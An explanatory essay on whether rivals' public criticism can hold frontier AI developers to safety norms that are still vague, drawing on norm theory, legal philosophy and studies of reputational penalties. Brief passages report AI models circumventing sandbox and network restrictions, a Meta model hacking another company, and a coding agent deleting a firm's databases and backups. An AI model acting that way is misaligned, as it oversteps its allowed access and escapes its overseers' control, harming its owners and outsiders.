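# Whether Reputational Pressure Among AI Developers Can Enforce Safety Norms That Are Not Yet Specified

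## Voluntary safety practices at AI companies and the question they raise

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable of the day. They publish safety reports on their models, along with policies for handling dangerous ones, and most of them began doing so before any law required it. When one company falls short of what the others do, researchers at its rivals sometimes criticise it in public.

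In July 2025, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, which is a report on a model's safety. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at rival OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Barak pointed out that other developers usually publish such a report with a new model. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, another rival, wrote that xAI had broken with "industry best practices".

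Both men appealed to a custom that companies followed only loosely. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their system cards, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. No written agreement settled what xAI had to publish, either. The company had not joined the promises that several rivals made at the White House in 2023. It had signed a later set at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which included a promise to report publicly on what its models can do, but the text set no deadline or minimum content for such a report.

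### The developers and their rivalry

The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American or American-owned. Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China also train large general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades nine such companies on their safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the first three places in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), though the best overall grade was a C+.

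California law has a narrower definition, based on computing power. Under Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that trains very efficiently might match the best models but fall outside the legal definition because it stays under the computing threshold.

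These companies sell similar products to many of the same customers and compete for the same researchers. They also need a lot of money, since a single frontier training run can cost billions of dollars. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that any company that pauses for safety falls behind competitors that don't. She draws on Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's 2024 argument that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety promises that reduce their returns, and that even a developer that starts out caring about safety therefore comes under pressure to behave like any other profit-seeking firm.

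A researcher who criticises a competitor's safety record may be sincere and still be helping his own employer. Barak evidently expected readers to suspect rivalry, since he began by writing that he had not wanted to post about a competitor and that "it's not about competition".

### System cards, safety frameworks and commitments

A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes how a developer tested a particular model, what risks the tests found and what safeguards the developer put in place. Outside researchers and officials rely on it because they usually cannot see the tests themselves.

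A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google has a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

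Under most frameworks, the developer names a capability that worries it, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests its models against the threshold, typically during training, before release and again afterwards. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters on what the model will answer or tighter security to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A framework may also cover cases where the safeguards are not good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares three early policies. All three set conditions for halting development and release, although several developers have since weakened such provisions.

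A framework is one kind of voluntary commitment, a public promise that a developer makes about its future conduct without being legally required to. Developers have also made joint promises, and two sets matter most here. In July 2023, seven American companies promised in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to test powerful new models for dangerous capabilities and to publish reports on them. In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including xAI, promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

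### How much the promises leave open

The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", but the text does not define "adequately". The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, including in the commitments to assess a model's risks before and during training and to consider outside evaluations. Signatories may also withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", which each company initially judges for itself. The document states that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

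The White House text is firmer on reporting. It lists what a report should contain, including the company's safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Its scope is weaker, because the promises apply only to models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text illustrates with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. "Current" could mean July 2023, which would cover nearly every leading model since then, or the day of release, which would exempt a company from reporting on a new model that only equals its rivals' best. The commitments also left open who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

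The companies' own frameworks have similar gaps. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate".

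These scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Some of the vagueness is excusable because there are no settled methods yet for measuring what a frontier model can do. The White House text itself describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a company that fixed every test in advance might commit itself to the wrong ones. Stelling and colleagues grant that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also found that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the state of the science cannot fully explain the low scores.

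Anyone can see that a system card is missing, but a critic will find it much harder to show that safeguards were not "adequate". The promise's wording leaves that judgment to the developer, which can reply that it judged them adequate.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Some of these practices are now required by California's SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A system card is enough if it contains the required information. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model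 helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. They must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

Releasing a model above the computing threshold without any report would therefore break California law today. The law does much less to settle how good the testing must be. Developers choose their own thresholds and describe their own safeguards, and the statute encourages but does not require them to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher thinks this is too small to deter anyone and compares it with OpenAI's valuation, which she puts at $730 billion.

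New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows the Californian model. The law firm Davis Polk lists some differences: developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million, and a state agency gains the power to make further rules. Those rules might eventually specify some of what the statute leaves general. The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". These companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

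The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers above the same computing threshold as California's law, and its Democratic sponsor wants to rewrite it so that it does not override stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that none of the three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

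### Two questions about criticism

Public criticism is one of the few things that might hold a developer to a safety practice the law does not require. The question of whether it can has two parts.

One question is whether criticism changes what a developer does. A critical post does not harm a developer by itself. The harm comes when someone whose opinion the developer depends on acts on the criticism, for example when a customer cancels a contract or a researcher turns down a job. A loss that a company suffers because others think worse of it is a reputational sanction. The prospect of one may be enough to change a company's plans.

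The other question is whether criticism works only if a norm is already in place, meaning a rule that companies follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect it of them. Perhaps customers and recruits react only when they can recognise a breach, which requires knowing the rule beforehand. Or repeated complaints about missing reports may be what made publishing them expected. If criticism can change what companies do, the answer determines whether to write the standard first or to start criticising and let the standard follow. The Grok 4 case does not settle the question, because the industry already had a habit of publishing system cards but no agreed terms for doing so.

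People who work on AI policy lean towards four broad answers:

- A standard must come first. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group of technology companies, takes this line on audits: lawmakers should begin by defining what an audit measures and against which standard, Keith reports.
- Pressure builds the standard. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says that its grading of companies is "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*; he is hardly a neutral witness, and the same round of grading found that leading developers had weakened their pledges.
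- Market competition and liability are enough, since customers can leave a developer they distrust and courts can make it pay for harm. The policy writer Dean Ball does not go as far as this in the argument Gallagher describes, but he would have technologists take the lead on standards because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers.
- Only law will do. The White House called its own 2023 commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in remarks that Tech Monitor quoted, welcomed the Seoul promises while insisting that regulation would have to accompany them.

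## What a norm is and how much of it can be left open

Whether criticism can work before a standard exists depends partly on what counts as a standard. The custom of publishing a system card, which xAI broke with Grok 4, left some of the card's details open, while a demand that companies develop AI at a safe pace leaves almost everything open.

### Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by the beliefs and preferences of the people who follow them. Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, sets out the conditions. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know the rule, know which situations it applies to, and prefer to follow it there on condition that they believe that:

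- enough other people follow it (Bicchieri calls these beliefs empirical expectations); and
- enough other people expect them to follow it (normative expectations). Some people also need to believe that the others might punish or reward them.

Someone who stopped believing either of these things would no longer want to follow the rule. The definition is about individuals, so applying it to companies means looking at the executives and staff who decide what to publish and when to release a model.

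Bicchieri restricts social norms to situations in which people's interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. Her main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each decide whether to publish a candid safety report, with the payoffs she uses. If both publish, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one publishes, it gets 0 and its silent rival gets 4. A developer that cares only about these payoffs stays silent whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so two such developers each get 1.

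Developers that accept a norm of publishing rank the outcomes differently. They most prefer that both publish, then that neither does, then staying silent while the other publishes, and finally publishing alone. Their best move now depends on what they expect the other to do. Suppose, for illustration, that these outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to such a developer, and that it assumes a rival will publish only if the rival accepts the norm too. It should then publish if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to accept the norm. Bicchieri notes that in experiments with repeated games of this kind, cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players defect. A few missing system cards might similarly deter companies that would otherwise have published.

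A norm can exist even when people do not follow it. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone and mended their roofs at night so they would not have to share food or return favours. They knew the norm and avoided situations where it applied. A developer could similarly call a launch a "preview" and argue that a norm about releases does not apply yet.

Whether a practice counts as a norm under this definition also depends on the population. Publishing system cards, for example, might be a norm among safety researchers but not among the executives they work for.

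### Habits, conventions, morals, promises and laws

Many things that everyone does are not social norms. In Bicchieri's example, people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, and each would do so even if everyone else stopped. AI developers measure how well their models write code, and would probably continue if their rivals stopped, because customers want to know.

People also copy each other without feeling obliged to, which Bicchieri calls following a descriptive norm. A new developer might copy the layout of its rivals' system cards because it assumes they know what they are doing, but nobody would blame it for choosing another layout. A convention is a stable pattern of this kind that helps people coordinate, such as the hand signals that traders use on the floor of a stock exchange. A trader who ignores the signals fails to make her trade, but nobody condemns her. People keep following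 conventions because doing so is in everyone's interest. Publishing unflattering test results or delaying a launch puts a company at a disadvantage, so a norm that requires either one needs support from other people's expectations.

A private moral judgement does not depend on what others do, so an engineer can go on thinking it wrong to release an untested model even if every rival releases one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) separates people's own beliefs about what ought to be done from their beliefs about what others think ought to be done, and reports that often only their beliefs about others affect behaviour. Most engineers in the industry could therefore share a moral view without it being a norm, if each thought the others disagreed.

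A promise commits the company that makes it, whatever other companies do. Sixteen organisations made the same promises in Seoul, but that alone did not create a social norm about safety frameworks. A norm would have formed only if enough of them came to expect the others to publish frameworks and preferred to publish their own if the others did. Critics can still appeal to the general norm that people should keep their promises, whatever the promise was about.

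Unlike social norms, laws have formal sanctions and officials with the authority to make and change them. Courts can also demand more than an industry expects of its members. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but this did not excuse the tugboat's owner, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI company that does what its rivals do might still be legally negligent.

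### Hart's difference between a habit and a rule

In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes habits from rules by how people react when someone deviates. He compares going to the cinema on Saturday nights with a rule that men must bare their heads in church. Nobody need object when someone skips the cinema, but others criticise a man who keeps his hat on in church, and people generally accept that his deviation is a good reason to criticise him. For a rule to exist, at least some members of the group must also see the behaviour as a standard for everyone. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way, and each also has views about how all players should move it.

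Hart thinks a rule can exist even when a minority break it and refuse to accept it as a standard, and that there is no definite answer to how many people have to accept it.

By this test, the reaction to Grok 4 is some evidence of a rule, since Barak and Marks criticised xAI for departing from what other developers do. It is weaker evidence that the people who run the companies accept the rule. A company accepts the rule if it apologises for a late card or offers an excuse, but not if it asks why it should publish one at all.

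Criticism does not always mean that there is a rule, though. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* describes an objection to Hart based on how people generally stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road. This is a practice, but there is no rule requiring it. Someone might well tell off a friend for standing too close to the traffic, but the reason would be the danger, not a broken rule. Critics can likewise call an AI company reckless without claiming that it has violated a norm.

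### The parts of a specified norm

A norm is fully specified when it settles seven things:

- conduct: what a company has to do, such as publish a report or run a test;
- threshold: how much is enough, or how much danger triggers the duty;
- who must comply: every AI company, for instance, or only those with the most capable models;
- timing: when the company has to act;
- evidence: what would show that it has or has not complied;
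- exceptions: what excuses it;
- judge: who decides whether it has complied.

A norm may settle only some of these parts, and it may settle a part only for some cases. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has them. The European Commission can also designate other models as equivalent. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead the Commission to do so, apart from a few measures such as a model's size and number of business users. Developers therefore know that the duties apply to a model above the threshold, but may not know whether they apply to one just below it.

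### Rules, standards and doubtful cases

Legal scholars draw a similar distinction between rules and standards. "Do not drive above 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive too fast" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court works out what a standard required afterward. Rules typically take more work to write. Standards take more work to use, because each person has to work out what the standard requires and a court then has to do so again. People are also more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

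*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how precise a norm is from when its content is decided. "Publish at least one page about safety" is crude, but a developer knows in advance what it means. "Test adequately" could eventually lead to very detailed requirements if someone were responsible for deciding individual cases.

No rule can settle every case in advance. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart writes that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning" and will also have a "penumbra of debatable cases" (quoted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*).

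Even the core may be less settled than it looks. Frederick Schauer, in the *New York University Law Review*, recounts the legal theorist Lon Fuller's question about patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule against vehicles was meant to keep out memorials. A system card raises the opposite problem, because a developer could publish a single paragraph under that title, which would fit the word but defeat the purpose.

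Hart did not think more careful drafting could remove all such doubts. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he argues that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that they don't fully know what they want until an unforeseen case forces them to choose. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has not yet decided whether a child's electric car is worth the noise, and settling the question before the case arises would mean deciding it "in the dark".

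He describes two ways the law deals with this. A legislature may require an industry to have "safe systems" of work and let a specialist body write the detailed rules, and it may be best to withhold penalties until those rules exist. Or the law may require reasonable care and let each person judge what that means, subject to correction by a court. People may then learn what was required only after failing to do it, but each decision that later courts treat as a precedent makes the standard more definite. Voluntary AI norms usually have neither a rule-making body nor a court behind them, so developers have to fill the gaps themselves.

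Even a very general standard has some clear cases. A factory with no safety measures does not have a "safe system", and a developer that runs no tests has not tested adequately. But Hart warns that such extremes are unlikely to come up in practice, and that the difficult cases lie between them. "Not yet specified" is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how many of the seven parts the norm settles and how many of the cases that actually arise have a clear answer.

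### No norm, a general norm, and one company's rule

People who say that AI has no agreed safety standard could mean any of three things.

There may be no norm at all. Suppose a critic attacks a developer for not publishing the names of its safety testers, when no developer publishes them or expects others to. The critic may have a good argument, but he has to persuade people that the practice matters before he can complain that anyone has fallen short of it.

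Companies may instead agree on a norm only in general terms, as they did in Seoul on intolerable risks. A critic and a company can then accept the same wording but disagree about whether the company has complied.

One company can also adopt a precise rule that its rivals do not accept. A developer might specify in its safety framework exactly which test result will stop a release. Among that company's staff, the rule could be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because they follow it and expect each other to. A rival that releases a model with the same test result has not broken any rule it agreed to. Critics can accuse the first company of breaking its word if it ignores its rule, but they cannot use the rule against the rival without first arguing that it should apply to everyone.

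A norm can be precise or shared without being both. A shared standard must be both, meaning that it is precisely specified and that several developers and their critics accept it as the measure of conduct.

### Four demands on AI developers

Four common demands differ a lot in how many parts they settle, going by their wording and by what developers usually do.

| Part | Publish a system card at release | Test adequately before deployment | Stop if the model is too dangerous | Develop at a safe pace |
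|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Settled, except for the card's contents | Partly settled: run tests, but which ones? | Partly settled: stop training, release or both? | Open |
| Threshold | Settled for a missing card, open for a thin one | Open | Open | Open |
| Who must comply | Mostly settled: frontier developers | Mostly settled: whoever deploys the model | Mostly settled: whoever develops the model | Open: each company or the whole industry? |
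| Timing | Mostly settled: by the day of release | Partly settled: does use inside the company count? | Open | Open |
| Evidence | Settled: anyone can look for the card | Open: outsiders rarely see the tests | Open | Open |
| Exceptions | Open: previews, small updates, secrets | Open | Open: what if a rival will not stop? | Open |
| Judge | Open, but a missing card needs little judging | Open: in practice, the developer | Open: in practice, the developer | Open |

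The demand for a system card is the most specified of the four, and California's SB 53 now specifies more of it for the models the law covers.

"Test adequately" has no agreed threshold, for good reasons. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a similar figure would not make sense for AI alignment, the problem of keeping highly capable systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people. Researchers have no record of past failures to calculate a rate from, the ways a system might fail are not well defined, and conditions keep changing. The range of possible inputs is also effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose system is safe. Navaie instead proposes rules for how researchers document and check their safety claims.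 Companies could similarly agree on who runs the tests and what records to keep, even if they could not agree on an acceptable probability of disaster.

A developer would clearly violate "Stop if the model is too dangerous" if it announced that its own model was too dangerous to release and then released it, but this is unlikely. In other cases, the dispute will be about whether the model is too dangerous. Developers that write conditions for a pause into their safety frameworks make the demand more definite, but each developer's conditions apply only to itself.

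The demand for a safe pace leaves unclear what conduct it covers. "Pace" could mean how quickly models become more capable, how often a company releases them, or how little time it spends testing each one, and a company could slow down in one respect while speeding up in another. The industry's pace also depends on several companies, so if they are together moving too fast, the demand leaves open which of them should slow down and by how much.

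## When criticism costs a developer something

Whether a demand is precise or vague, a developer has little reason to meet it unless ignoring it costs something. Critics can rarely impose that cost themselves, so a reputational sanction depends on a chain of five steps:

- someone observes what the company did;
- someone judges that it was wrong;
- someone publicises that judgement;
- other people believe it; and
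- some of them act on it, by withholding something the company needs.

The company loses nothing if any of the five steps fails. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones did. Bad conduct then leads to a loss only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A developer that would save $50 million by skipping some tests, and lose $100 million if all five steps succeeded, has an expected loss of about $33 million, which is less than it saves.

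Whether criticism harms a developer depends more on whether people believe it than on whether it is true. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the case of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. Google's AI search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to the company's complaint, customers who saw the claim cancelled their contracts, and it lost $25 million in sales in 2024.

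### What each audience can withhold

Customers can cancel subscriptions or move their work to a rival, which is easy for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters but harder for a business that has built its software around one company's models. Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European arm, wants competition rules to stop AI companies from locking customers in as AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) become part of everyday work, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Without such rules, customers may stay with a developer even if they believe its critics.

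Researchers can leave a developer or turn down a job there. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta made offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars to lure leading researchers from OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic. Losing a few such people could therefore hurt a developer badly. Researchers can also judge a safety complaint better than most customers can. But a company with a poor reputation may be able to keep its staff by paying them more, in which case the sanction is a higher wage bill. And if the people who leave are the ones who care most about safety, the company also loses its internal critics.

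Investors can refuse to buy a company's shares or insist on a lower price. They showed little sign of doing either when Anthropic offered its shares to the public. The company disclosed that people had observed models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", or getting around limits on what they could reach. The offer still reportedly drew orders for six times the available shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Investors may have thought the risk was small, already reflected in the price, or no worse than at other AI companies.

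Officials can open investigations, award contracts elsewhere or refuse favours. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that rivals could agree to slow down. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, Thomas reported for Reuters. Officials can also impose legal penalties such as fines. These are not themselves reputational sanctions, but public criticism may prompt an official to investigate.

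Insurers can refuse cover, limit it or charge more. They often test an AI system in simulations before they insure it, which amounts to an informal audit, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. This should make them a well-informed audience, since they lose money if they misjudge a developer, but they sell the largest developers very little specialised cover. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million, while the biggest companies want billions of dollars of cover.

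Many insurers are instead withdrawing coverage for AI risks in general. Bloomberg Law notes that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in American liability policies. One reason is that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thinks the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 connected claims. An exclusion that applies to every AI model gives no developer a reason to be safer than its rivals. To create that incentive, insurers would have to charge careful developers less than careless ones.

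### How economists measure a reputational loss

Economists have tried to measure reputational sanctions by looking at share prices. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and use this to predict what the shares would have done on the days around an announcement of misconduct. The difference between the actual and predicted return is the abnormal return. Part of any abnormal fall reflects the fines and compensation that the company will have to pay, so they subtract these:

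reputational loss = abnormal fall in market value − fines − compensation

The remainder is an estimate of how much investors expect the company's future business to suffer, for example because customers will leave or lenders will charge more.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, applied this method to listed companies, British and foreign, that British regulators penalised between 2001 and 2011. American cases are hard to study because the news often comes out over several years, through an investigation, charges, a settlement and private lawsuits. British regulators in this period normally announced a case only once, when they had finished it and set the penalty. Armour and colleagues narrowed 341 cases to 40 by dropping those about individuals or unlisted companies, those where the news had leaked, and those where other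 news or an uncertain bill for compensation might have moved the share price.

They then separated misconduct that harmed a company's own customers or investors, such as selling people unsuitable mortgage policies, from misconduct that harmed outsiders, such as weak checks against money laundering. The results below are percentages of the company's market value and cover the period from the day before the announcement to the day after.

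| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 |
| Abnormal change in share value | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Average fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Average compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

Neither gain in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of market value. Armour and colleagues describe this as nearly nine times the fines, but it is about five times the fines and compensation combined.

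Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found much the same for American polluters, whose victims are mostly outsiders. They collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the same title. The first press reports of an allegation cut share values by an average of 1.69%, but legal costs could explain the whole loss. In cases with penalty data, fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of market value, while share value fell by only 0.62%. After they excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss appeared to be reputational, but that portion was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For fraud, by contrast, Mirova notes that earlier work by the same economists attributed more than 90% of the penalty to lost reputation.

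### How far to trust the finding

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) used the original data to reproduce the earlier finding of no significant reputational penalty for environmental violations, and found the same in more recent cases. Wehrly also worked on the original study, so the replication was not wholly independent.

The British sample is small, with only 14 cases of harm to outsiders. Half of those were failures to report transactions properly, which investors may have regarded as paperwork. If so, the difference might reflect how serious the misconduct was rather than who it harmed. But the regulator was supposed to set higher fines for more serious misconduct, and the fines for harming outsiders were larger relative to the companies' value. The difference shrank but did not disappear when Armour and colleagues controlled for payment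 size, company size, industry and whether the case came after the start of the financial crisis. When they excluded fewer cases, leaving 80, the average fall for harm to customers or investors was only 1.32%, while harm to outsiders still had almost no effect.

Shareholders probably lose more through reputation when a company harms the people it deals with than when it breaks a rule without harming them. Customers whose bank has cheated other customers worry about being next, but they can expect the same service as before if it has only failed to report a trade.

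These studies provide less evidence about how well criticism works. They start from allegations or findings that a company broke the law, so a regulator, prosecutor or plaintiff had usually already observed and judged its conduct. An AI researcher who calls a rival's safeguards inadequate has to establish this without that help. Armour and colleagues also found that larger companies tended to lose a smaller share of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them. Criticism may therefore be less effective at disciplining companies as large as Google or Meta.

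### Harm to outsiders and harm to customers

Many of the worst AI risks fall mainly on outsiders. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, few of the victims would be the developer's customers, and the customers' software would work as well as before. Much smaller incidents can also harm mainly outsiders. In the summer of 2026, a Meta model hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Meta's customers might well worry that their own systems would be next, but they would have less reason to leave if they thought the model attacked only other people's computers.

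If AI companies resemble polluters and banks in this respect, market reputation will protect outsiders poorly, and the law will have to supply most of the deterrent. In a VoxEU column on finance, Armour, Mayer and Polo argue that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harming outsiders than for harming customers or investors, because markets already punish harm to customers and investors. Wolf River Electric has turned to the courts, suing Google for more than $110 million. Critics worried about outsiders may therefore achieve more by persuading officials than by persuading customers.

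The comparison is imperfect. A severe enough accident would harm customers and investors too, and even a moderate one might lead to laws that cut a developer's profits. Investors who foresaw this would have a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders. Some customers and researchers also object morally to harming strangers, and researchers may be harder to replace than a bank's customers.

Unreliable models are different because they harm the developer's own customers. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The founder described the incident publicly, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He had seen the damage himself and wanted to warn other businesses, which had good reason to listen. The agent had used an access token with too many permissions, so readers could disagree about how much the model was to blame.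 But a developer whose agents kept deleting customers' data would soon lose customers, whether or not its rivals had agreed on a standard for agents.

The same defect can also endanger both customers and strangers. An agent that ignores its restrictions might delete its owner's files or break into a stranger's server. If customers punish the developer for the deleted files and the developer fixes the underlying fault, strangers benefit too. But the fix does not protect strangers when an owner asks the agent to break into their server.

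### Rivals as critics

Developers know more than almost anyone else about testing frontier models, so their researchers should be able to spot bad practice that customers and officials would miss. But listeners have reason to doubt what a company says about its competitors. Tom's Hardware reports that Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" that American companies were asking for slower development just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. Von Thun warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Both still thought many of the safety concerns were sincere.

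A listener can discount a rival's criticism without thinking that the rival is lying. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is unsafe. A rival would complain about 90% of unsafe models, but also about 60% of safe ones because complaining is good for business. By Bayes' rule, its complaint should raise her estimate only to about 27%. An employee who risks his job by criticizing the developer might complain about just 50% of unsafe models, but only 10% of safe ones. His complaint should raise her estimate to about 56%.

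Criticism that goes against the critic's interest is therefore more persuasive. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in 2026 and warned that building superintelligent systems was a danger to humanity. His resignation helped start an industry-wide debate about slowing down, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zuckerberg counters call to slow AI, says labs have incentive for safety*. Giving up a job is good evidence that a person believes his own warning, though it does not prove the warning correct. A researcher who stays at one company and criticises another makes no such sacrifice. He can still persuade people if they can check what he says, as anyone could check whether Grok 4 had a system card.

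The other difficulty is that critics do the work and take the risks, but share the benefits. Finding a flaw in a competitor's testing takes time, and publicising it may bring retaliation or a lawsuit. Independent researchers may fear that a developer they criticise will not hire them later. If the criticism succeeds, everyone is safer, including people who kept quiet. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and people tend to provide too little of it.

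Suppose ten developers would each gain $2 million if someone exposed one company's weak safeguards, because an accident at that company could damage them all. Exposing the safeguards would cost the critic $5 million. Together the ten would gain $20 million, but none would pay $5 million to gain $2 million, so each waits for another to do it.

A rival might still find criticising another company worthwhile if it expected to win some of that company's customers, but this prospect of gain also makes its criticism less credible. Outside groups with charitable funding, such as the Future of Life Institute, avoid some of this conflict of interest but usually know less about what happens inside the companies.

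### Zuckerberg's case for leaving it to each company

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks companies have enough reason to be safe without coordination. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, he wrote on X that every laboratory has the incentive and the ability to train its models safely (quoted in ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026, and by Asianet Newsable). His main reasons were that people will not want agents that are "misaligned with them", meaning agents that don't do what they ask, so a laboratory that neglects alignment will lose to its competitors, and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking others to do the same.

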